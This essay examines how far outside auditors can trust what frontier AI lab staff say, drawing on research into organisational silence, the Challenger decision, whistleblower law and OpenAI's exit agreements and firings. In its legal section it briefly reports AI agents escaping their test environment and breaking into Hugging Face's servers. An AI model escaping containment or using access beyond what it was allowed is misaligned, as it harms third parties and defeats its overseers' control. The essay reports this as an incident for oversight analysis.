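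If an auditor had asked those engineers in 1985 whether anyone was breaking safety rules, most could sincerely have said no. They would have admitted that the shuttle was flying with a known flaw, but they would not have called it a violation, and they could have produced the signed paperwork that allowed it.

The same thing could happen with a test at an AI lab. Suppose the invented lab's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. One model completes 8 per cent. The team investigates, decides that some of the tasks were too easy, signs an exception and releases the model, and nothing bad happens. When the next model completes 12 per cent, the team compares that with the previous model's 8 per cent instead of the 5 per cent limit. An engineer who joins at that point has never seen anyone apply the limit, and will honestly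 tell an auditor that the lab always follows its process.

Vaughan's account is more favorable to NASA's managers than the commission's, and some of her evidence came from those managers, who had reason to prefer "mistake" to "misconduct". She compared what people told investigators with documents showing what they had done at the time, and she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed. They offered only minor corrections, but few people would dispute an account that clears them of wrongdoing. The one real objection came from Boisjoly, who told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her finding about the three supposed violations is more secure because it rests on NASA's written rules rather than on testimony.

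### Is talk cheap?

Vaughan used interviews partly to learn what the documents meant. Many sociologists use them to learn how people behave, and *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) argues that this is often a mistake. It calls the mistake the *attitudinal fallacy*, "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". Its examples include LaPiere's letters to hotels and a more recent experiment by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian on whether employers would hire black men with criminal records. Employers' survey answers implied that such an applicant had a 61.7 per cent chance of hearing back, but the figure was 14.7 per cent when men actually applied.

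Jerolmack and Khan don't think the employers were necessarily lying, because people respond to the situation they are in, and reading about an imaginary applicant is different from meeting a real one. They also cite a study of factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher suspected that the workers were really reporting how often they pictured themselves going. An engineer asked how often they challenge a launch decision may also be reporting how often they picture themselves doing it.

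Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that what people say predicts what they do in some areas, such as voting, and that interviews can help reconstruct past events or practices that a researcher can't observe. But they want anyone who infers conduct from talk to show first that this kind of talk predicts this kind of conduct.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. Interviews can reveal how people classify things, what they feel and what they imagine, which an observer cannot see directly. An observer can also miss facts that explain why two people act differently in the same situation, such as whether they have family to fall back on. Two researchers might both stay silent in a launch meeting, one because they have no objection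 and the other because losing the job would mean leaving the country, and someone watching could not tell these reasons apart.

Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews have faults of their own. Interviews encourage people to tell a coherent story, and in hindsight a life seems to have had a direction that it lacked at the time.

Jerolmack and Khan's argument applies most to general claims by AI lab staff, such as "People here speak up," and to statements about what staff would do. An outsider should give such statements little weight without evidence that they predict conduct. The argument barely applies to an engineer who watched a test and reports, "The test stopped on day six," because Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can reconstruct past events of this sort.

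Lamont and Swidler defend interviews as evidence of attitudes, such as whether staff dread the launch review, and of meaning, such as what a team counts as a failed test. Their defence gives no reason to believe that a test took place. For behaviour that is hard to observe, they say only that interviews may be the best method available and that the results need great caution.

Jerolmack and Khan prefer watching people to asking them questions, but few outsiders will get to sit in on a lab's launch meetings, and more often they will have to choose between testimony and records. The Challenger commission had the records but misread them because it had no one to explain their vocabulary.

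### A share of the decision

An employee may remember perfectly, speak frankly and know all the jargon, yet have seen only part of what happened. Thirty-four people in three places took part in the Challenger teleconference, and each knew only what happened in their own room and what they heard over the line. Neither NASA nor the contractor brought them all together afterwards to review the call. When they read Vaughan's reconstruction years later, they were surprised, and some were shocked.

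NASA's top officials had a different partial view. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the final level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had been left out. Los Alamos had divided its work even more finely. A group of women spent weeks calculating how the explosive would crush the core, using mechanical calculators, with some adding, some multiplying and some cubing. Any of them could have vouched for her own arithmetic, but an investigator would have learned very little about the bomb from it.

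In the invented lab, the engineer may not know who decided that six days was enough, and the manager may have read a summary that didn't include the length of the test. If the lab also restricts who can see its unreleased models, the colleague on another team couldn't have checked. The manager could honestly tell an auditor that there was no problem with the test, while the engineer could honestly complain that management had ignored a problem with it.

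## Why do employees keep quiet about safety problems?

The engineer in the invented lab could settle the argument about the shortened test, but may never mention it to anyone. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) introduced the term "organisational silence" for cases where many employees withhold information about possible problems. The term describes a workplace where most people who notice a problem keep it from their superiors, rather than a single engineer who stays quiet.

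In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their argument written for managers, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to the top of the organisation. Managers dislike criticism, especially from subordinates, and many believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, so they make decisions centrally and ask for little feedback. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear no objections and may think that everyone agrees with them.

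Morrison and Milliken's account is a theory, and it allows that employees may be wrong about the danger of speaking up. They give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. An outsider therefore can't conclude from employees' silence that managers punish people for speaking up.

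### What people held back

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common concern was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, closely followed by problems with how the organisation worked. A man at a not-for-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

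The 85 per cent figure includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it doesn't measure the share of concerns that go unspoken. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes who knew the study's topic, which may have attracted people with a relevant experience to describe. A more useful result for an outsider is that 26 of the 34 who had kept quiet had some reason to think that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

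In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, the management scholar Amy Edmondson describes a larger set of interviews from a setting closer to an AI lab. She and James Detert asked more than 230 employees, at all levels of a multinational high-tech company, about times when they had or hadn't spoken up to someone senior. The employees had withheld ideas for improving the work as well as bad news, even though a manager would have little reason to punish such ideas.

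Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, explain this by unwritten rules that employees take for granted. A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, lists five, which amount to roughly this:

- Don't criticise something the boss may feel attached to.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
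- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

The rule about solid data is especially hard to meet in safety testing. An engineer who worries that a test missed something because it was cut from ten days to six can't prove it, because the evidence would have come from the four missing days.

People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can simply seem wrong or out of place. An employee who feels that way could truthfully tell an auditor that they aren't afraid to raise concerns, yet never raise any.

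People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when no boss is involved. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their 1970 experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for the messenger. In a later field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. People returned more of the cards that carried good news for the addressee, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

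Those who found the postcards had nothing to fear from a stranger's anger, so something besides self-protection probably influenced them. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, suggests that it may be private discomfort at upsetting the recipient. Participants were as reluctant to give bad news when the recipient had contacted them by email or text message as when the two were face to face. Rosen and Tesser also found that people would rather give bad news to an uninvolved third party than to the person it concerns, so auditors and journalists may hear things that a chief executive doesn't.

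### Four reasons, and what each one hides

An outsider's ability to get past an employee's silence depends on the reason for it. The obvious reason is *fear of punishment*. Nine of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned losing a job or a promotion. More of them worried about social penalties. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Fear probably suppresses the most serious accounts first, since managers would most want to punish those, so the complaints that reach an outsider may make a lab look better than it is. A promise to keep names secret can help, but only if staff believe it and the details don't give the speaker away.

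Ten interviewees thought that nothing would change if they spoke up. Someone who doesn't expect their boss to act may still talk freely to an auditor with the power to do so, but their silence at work makes the lab's internal records misleading. If staff report fewer concerns this year than last, the lab may have fixed its problems, or staff may have stopped reporting them.

Loyalty may be harder for an outside auditor to overcome than for a boss, because telling an auditor could get a colleague into more trouble. Eight interviewees worried about harming someone else, including a woman who liked her boss and thought he would feel she was "snitching" if she went over his head. Anonymity doesn't solve this, because it protects only the speaker. A loyal engineer may still say that the test stopped on day six but refuse to say who stopped it.

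People also keep quiet because they assume that someone else will report the problem. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees at a Fortune 500 electronics company, who were less willing to raise a problem if they thought many colleagues knew about it. The same researchers found this effect in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. It remained after they accounted for whether people felt safe and thought speaking up would make a difference. A summary by the Institute for Public Relations adds that people were even less likely to speak up when they thought their peers had a closer relationship with the manager.

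A safety problem that is widely known within a lab may be missing from its reporting system because each employee expects someone else to report it. This kind of silence is probably the easiest for an outsider to break, because an employee who is asked directly can no longer leave it to someone else.

Research gives reason to doubt that fear explains most silence, although fear gets most of the attention. BI Norwegian Business School (2021) reports that, in a study covering 33 countries, people in societies with steep hierarchies were no more likely than others to keep quiet out of fear. They tended instead to conform, accept things passively and avoid conflict.

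Morrison's more recent review covers 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. According to *Employee Voice and Silence*, Psych Safety's summary of the review, Morrison points out that the standard questionnaires don't ask about reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud. Most of what researchers know therefore concerns ordinary workplace problems and suggestions. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that people behave similarly when the problem is a broken safety rule.

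The review also reports that employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony. A lab can therefore receive many reports through these channels but very few about its most serious problems.

### The hospital units with the most errors

If employees keep quiet more in some workplaces than in others, a low number of reports doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Edmondson discovered this by accident in a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises in detail. She had expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors.

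The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Separately, Edmondson sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

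The results were the reverse of what she had expected. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Error rates also had a correlation of 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. Either good managers made nurses careless, or nurses with good managers were more willing to let others find out about their mistakes.

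Several checks favoured the second explanation. The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Unpreventable drug reactions showed no relationship with leadership, which suggests that the investigators weren't finding more of everything in the well-led units. Edmondson also separated the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. The correlation was 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, too weak to distinguish from chance.

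Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff in all eight units, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. The nurse manager in the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. A nurse in one of the punitive units, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

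Eight units is a very small sample, and even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledges that she couldn't separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. The study therefore supports only the claim that staff report more when they see their leaders as open, and that this can be enough to reverse a ranking based on reported errors. It doesn't establish that the open units were safer.

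The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one lab botches 10 safety tests in a year and its staff report 80 per cent of them, while another botches 40 and its staff report 10 per cent. The first lab will have eight reports and the second four. An outsider who knows only the number of reports can't tell which lab botched more tests.

The share of errors that staff report can be tiny. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. Many of those errors were probably too trivial for anyone to fill in a form about. An auditor could still make the same comparison at an AI lab by finding failed or shortened tests in the computer logs and checking how many of them anyone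 had reported.

### When nobody complains

Labs and their defenders can point out that no employee has complained about a particular test. The more likely employees would have been to complain if something had gone wrong, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose ten people know the invented lab's test stopped on day six, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling an auditor, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance of speaking, the chance that all ten stay silent falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

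These figures determine how much the silence should change the auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 50% chance that the test was cut short, and assumes that nobody would complain about a test that ran in full. If *s* is the chance that all ten would keep quiet about a shortened test, then hearing no complaints should change the auditor's estimate from 50% to *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Chance that each person speaks | Chance that all ten stay silent | Chance that the test was cut short, given silence |
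|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, independently | 60 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 30 per cent, independently | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Either 55 per cent for everyone or 5 per cent for everyone, with equal probability | 30 per cent | 23 per cent |

The last row is the most realistic, because people who work together share a boss and hear the same rumours. The auditor doesn't know whether this is an open lab, where each person has a 55 per cent chance of speaking, or a fearful one, where each has a 5 per cent chance. The average chance of speaking is 30 per cent, as in the row above, but total silence is about ten times as likely. It would almost never happen at an open lab, but it would happen 60 per cent of the time at a fearful one, because whatever keeps one person quiet also affects the other nine.

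Extra witnesses also help less when they share the same fear. If twenty people know about a problem instead of ten, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of speaking, the chance that nobody speaks is less than 0.1 per cent. With shared fear, as in the last row, it is about 18 per cent.

Employees who assume that someone else will report a problem are less likely to report it themselves, which can cancel the benefit of having more witnesses. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person has a 30 per cent chance of speaking up when ten people know about a problem, but only a 10 per cent chance when thirty do. The chance that everyone stays silent then rises slightly, from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. The studies of open secrets don't establish how steeply willingness to speak up falls in a real company as more people know.

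Complaints aren't independent of one another either. *You Speak, I Speak* reports two experiments, with 661 and 548 people, and a field study of 549, in which people were more willing to make a suggestion at work after seeing a colleague make one. If the same is true of safety complaints, one person speaking up could lead to a dozen complaints at one lab, while a lab with equally serious problems would have none if nobody went first. An auditor who receives twelve complaints should therefore find out how many of the people complaining had seen the problem for themselves before the first complaint.

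### Are AI researchers different?

One objection to applying all this to frontier labs is that AI researchers are famously outspoken, and the good ones could find another job quickly. Some have resigned with public warnings, and colleagues who stayed have endorsed those warnings under their own names. AI researchers may therefore behave differently from a bank clerk who fears losing a job and being unable to pay the mortgage.

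Thirteen of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed linked their silence to personal circumstances such as inexperience or a junior position. Morrison and two colleagues later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys and found that feeling powerless is a key factor in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. A senior researcher with rare skills should feel less powerless than most employees and therefore be more likely to speak.

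Pay and education don't seem to be enough on their own to get employees to speak up. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that a survey of 439 full-time employees by Detert and two colleagues found no difference by education or income in how much people withheld. The employees who kept even their good ideas to themselves worked for a high-tech company. Neither group came from a frontier lab, and there seems to be no comparable study of frontier lab employees.

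Being able to find another job easily also weakens only some of the reasons for silence. It makes dismissal less frightening, although contracts, unvested shares or a work visa can still make it hard to leave. Employees may be just as reluctant to hurt a friend, and just as doubtful that management will listen. They may also fear a reputation for being difficult, which could follow them from one lab to the next. And they may still assume that someone closer to the chief executive will mention the problem.

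The public warnings are weaker evidence of openness than they look, because outsiders can't count the employees who kept quiet. Many of the warnings also concern the future of AI in general. Saying that a colleague's test ended four days early is different from saying that the whole industry is moving too fast, because it accuses someone the speaker works with.

Morrison's review also describes a study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), which combined earlier research and followed employees for six months. It suggests that speaking up and staying silent aren't simple opposites. How much people spoke up depended mostly on whether they thought it would have an effect, while how much they held back depended mostly on whether they felt safe. The same person can therefore do a lot of both. An engineer might argue with the chief executive about the future of AI every week and still tell nobody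 that the test stopped on day six.

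## What can AI lab staff lawfully say, and what does it cost them?

An engineer who decides to tell an outsider about the shortened test may have signed a contract that forbids it. An engineer who talks could also lose their job, a large sum in shares or the right to stay in the country. Some employees have much more to lose than others, so these pressures affect who speaks as well as what they say.

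### What a willing witness can lose

Nearly every lab employee has a duty of confidentiality, usually under a contract signed before starting work. The duty covers facts the company hasn't published, such as how it trained a model or what a test found, and normally continues after the employee leaves. An engineer may breach it by announcing that a test stopped on day six, but probably not by saying "I no longer trust this company."

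A non-disparagement clause would forbid the second statement. It bars the signer from criticizing the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret, but allows praise. Employers often put it in an exit agreement, so it mainly binds former staff.

Labs also pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and people who leave early generally lose whatever hasn't vested. Even vested equity can be hard to sell while a company is private. Staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company can influence who takes part. A former employee with valuable vested shares may therefore still need the company's goodwill to sell them.

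Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. Dismissal has harsher consequences for a researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, because the visa depends on an employer's sponsorship. The researcher generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country, while a citizen can look for work for as long as their savings last.

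### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million at risk.

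Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had allowed it, and said he hadn't known but should have.

Piper then published details of the documents. The incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Altman had signed the papers in April 2023. Other executives had signed exit letters telling people they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

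Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about the terms, but not that he had read them, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted. The documents are better evidence of the threat than of what Altman knew. OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but a person who received one of those letters had good reason to believe that it could.

Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where those obligations were mutual, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

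The secrecy clause had made the problem almost impossible to see from outside. Suppose 40 of the 100 people who leave a lab have serious criticisms, and 36 of those 40 sign an agreement not to criticize the lab or mention the agreement itself. Outsiders will hear from at most four critics and won't know that the other 36 have agreed to keep quiet.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that the secrecy terms in their contracts were too broad to let them speak about the risks they saw, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

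- Companies should not use agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- If other channels have failed, companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks.

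The last of these is the most contentious, because it would leave employees to judge when the other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which is evidence that they thought speaking out was risky.

US senators soon raised the subject in a letter, which Senator Schatz's office published. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had them itself.

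### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect certain people who take certain concerns to certain recipients. They don't give employees a general right to talk about their work, and someone who doesn't meet all three conditions may have no protection. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | Which concerns | Whom they can tell | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
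| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | 1 January 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, normally after trying to notify the employer | January 2022, in its present form |
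| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | 2 August 2026 |
| Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC | August 2011 |

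SB 53 is the most important of these for the many lab staff who work in California. In the invented example, the engineer who ran the test probably has a job that qualifies for its protections, but the colleague on another team may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting a danger, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. But an employee can also report a violation of the Act without showing such a risk. The Act requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the invented lab is that large and its published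 framework promises a ten-day test, stopping on day six may be a violation, which the engineer can report. The colleague could report it too, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency.

If the ten days appear only in an internal policy, the engineer has to show reasonable cause to believe that the shortened test created a catastrophic danger. The colleague probably has no protection. Whether a lab's staff can safely report that a test was cut by four days can therefore depend on where the lab wrote down the ten days.

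New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower clause. Staff in New York have to rely on section 740, which already covers reports of dangers that break no law. Once the RAISE Act is in force, they will also be able to report violations of it under that section.

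In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a secure and anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026, so for about eight months employees could report breaches through the channel but lacked that protection. The Directive protects someone who goes to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

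The SEC's rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In July 2024, according to The Washington Post, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The rule would help an employee who believed that a lab had misled its investors about safety testing, but not one who only thought the testing was poor.

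### Dangerous but legal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues use this incident to show the gap in American law. They think it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand that the test environment would not contain the models. A weak test environment may be dangerous without breaking any law, and the damage it is likely to cause may be far below California's threshold.

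Trade secrets law has a similar gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would narrow the gap. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if no one had broken the law. Federal law already uses that standard for government employees. The bill would cover reports made inside the company as well as to the authorities, and would stop employers from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration.

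In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposal, thought the amendment gave it the best chance of a vote, but it was still only a proposal when they wrote in August. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections should survive if one passes.

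### What the companies promise

A company can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows the five highest scorers and three of the points that most affect what outsiders hear.

| Company | Overall | Exempts safety reports from secrecy and non-disparagement terms | Protects responsible disclosure to the media | Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies |
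|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may mean only that the institute found no information. Some high scores are weak evidence too, because they rest on the company's own survey answers. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so outsiders can't check its perfect score for protecting disclosures to the media. None of the nine companies scored above zero for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for having an outsider certify that its system works.

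In its survey answers, OpenAI chose the option that its policy broadly protects disclosure to external parties, which the question said could include journalists. But it added in a footnote that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, which may substantially narrow the answer. In another answer, OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, and that it now used non-disparagement clauses only where the promise was mutual.

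Meta's policy scored fairly well, but the Future of Life Institute judged that the company's conduct undermined it. Meta had taken Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, to arbitration over her memoir about working there, arguing that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. She still testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Her case wasn't about AI testing, but it shows that Meta may enforce similar agreements against staff at its AI lab who sign them.

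### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The index's evidence stops in early June 2026. About four months later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company insisted the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

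The three gave a much more detailed account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about models that would be harder to monitor. Each also answered a separate allegation or rumour:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter maintains that he made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
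- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. The letter describes him as checking with his managers and removing sensitive details before sharing anything.

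A detailed account is easier to check, though it may still be false. IT tickets and email logs should show when Wang asked to lose access and when she reported the mistake. Dated copies of OpenAI's policies would help show whether Korbak broke a rule that existed at the time. OpenAI presumably holds these records. It may have good reasons for saying little, such as the privacy of former employees or the risk of a lawsuit, so its silence on the details doesn't show that it has no case.

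A similar imbalance arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi prefaced the details of the firing with "at least according to Leopold".

In the letter, the three former employees also claim that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They had just left the company and were describing other people's attitudes, and no published survey supports or contradicts them. But staff can become more careful without knowing who is right. If someone's job includes talking to an outside evaluator and the limits are unclear, saying less is safer. OpenAI had already scored zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies.

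### The case for secrecy

Labs have secrets worth keeping. A description of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone make another model do the same, and details of a lab's security could help someone steal its models. Competitors would also like to know how a lab trains its systems. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets.

Secrecy can also make internal debate more honest. A researcher who expects to see a memo in the newspaper may leave out the most worrying paragraph, and managers may invite fewer people to the next meeting. Leaks can do other harm too. Korbak and colleagues say the article in The Information undermined their own work on getting companies to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor. OpenAI defended the firings by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust".

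These arguments justify keeping training methods, security details and some test results from the public, but not keeping test results from a regulator that can keep them confidential. They hardly support non-disparagement clauses, since confidentiality duties already cover the secrets and non-disparagement clauses add a ban on unfavourable opinions.

### Which way each pressure pushes

Confidentiality obligations make staff leave out details, whether their accounts are alarming or reassuring. A former employee who knows that a test stopped on day six may have to say only "I lost confidence in the testing", so a vague warning doesn't mean the speaker has nothing specific to report. Confidentiality still favours the company overall, because the company can choose to publish good test results and employees can't lawfully publish bad ones.

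Non-disparagement clauses give outsiders too favourable a picture of a lab because they block only criticism. Unsold equity usually has the same effect, because holders gain if the company's value rises and may need the company's cooperation to sell.

Current staff sound calmer than they are because they fear dismissal. Former staff who were fired have less to lose and may be angry, so their accounts may be too harsh. An outsider who hears only from these two groups may get conflicting accounts and no moderate ones. Staff who depend on a visa mostly stay silent because of their immigration status, so if a lab relies on them to run its tests, outsiders will hear less from the people who saw the most.

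Whistleblower law can encourage staff to overstate dangers. An employee in California who fears a moderate danger has a reason to call it catastrophic, because the law protects only reports of catastrophic risks or violations of law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, so someone worried about poor testing has a reason to describe it as fraud against investors.

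## Do employee surveys and reports predict accidents and misconduct?

Fear, loyalty and legal risk distort what staff tell outsiders, but their answers could still be informative on average. Researchers have tested this by collecting staff answers and counting later accidents in factories, hospitals and power stations, and later fraud at large companies. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a frontier lab.

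### Safety climate and injuries

The largest body of evidence comes from safety-climate questionnaires, in which staff rate statements such as "Managers here put safety before production". *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies, many of which compared climate scores with accidents and injuries. In these comparisons, a negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents.

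The average correlation between climate scores and accident rates was −0.39 when the studies compared whole groups, such as teams or worksites, but only −0.14 when they compared individuals. If both measures followed bell curves, a group with a below-average climate score would have an above-average accident rate about 63 per cent of the time. For an individual, the figure would be about 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

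Both correlations include a correction for imprecise questionnaires. The raw figures, −0.34 and −0.11, matter more to an auditor, who has to work with an imprecise questionnaire.

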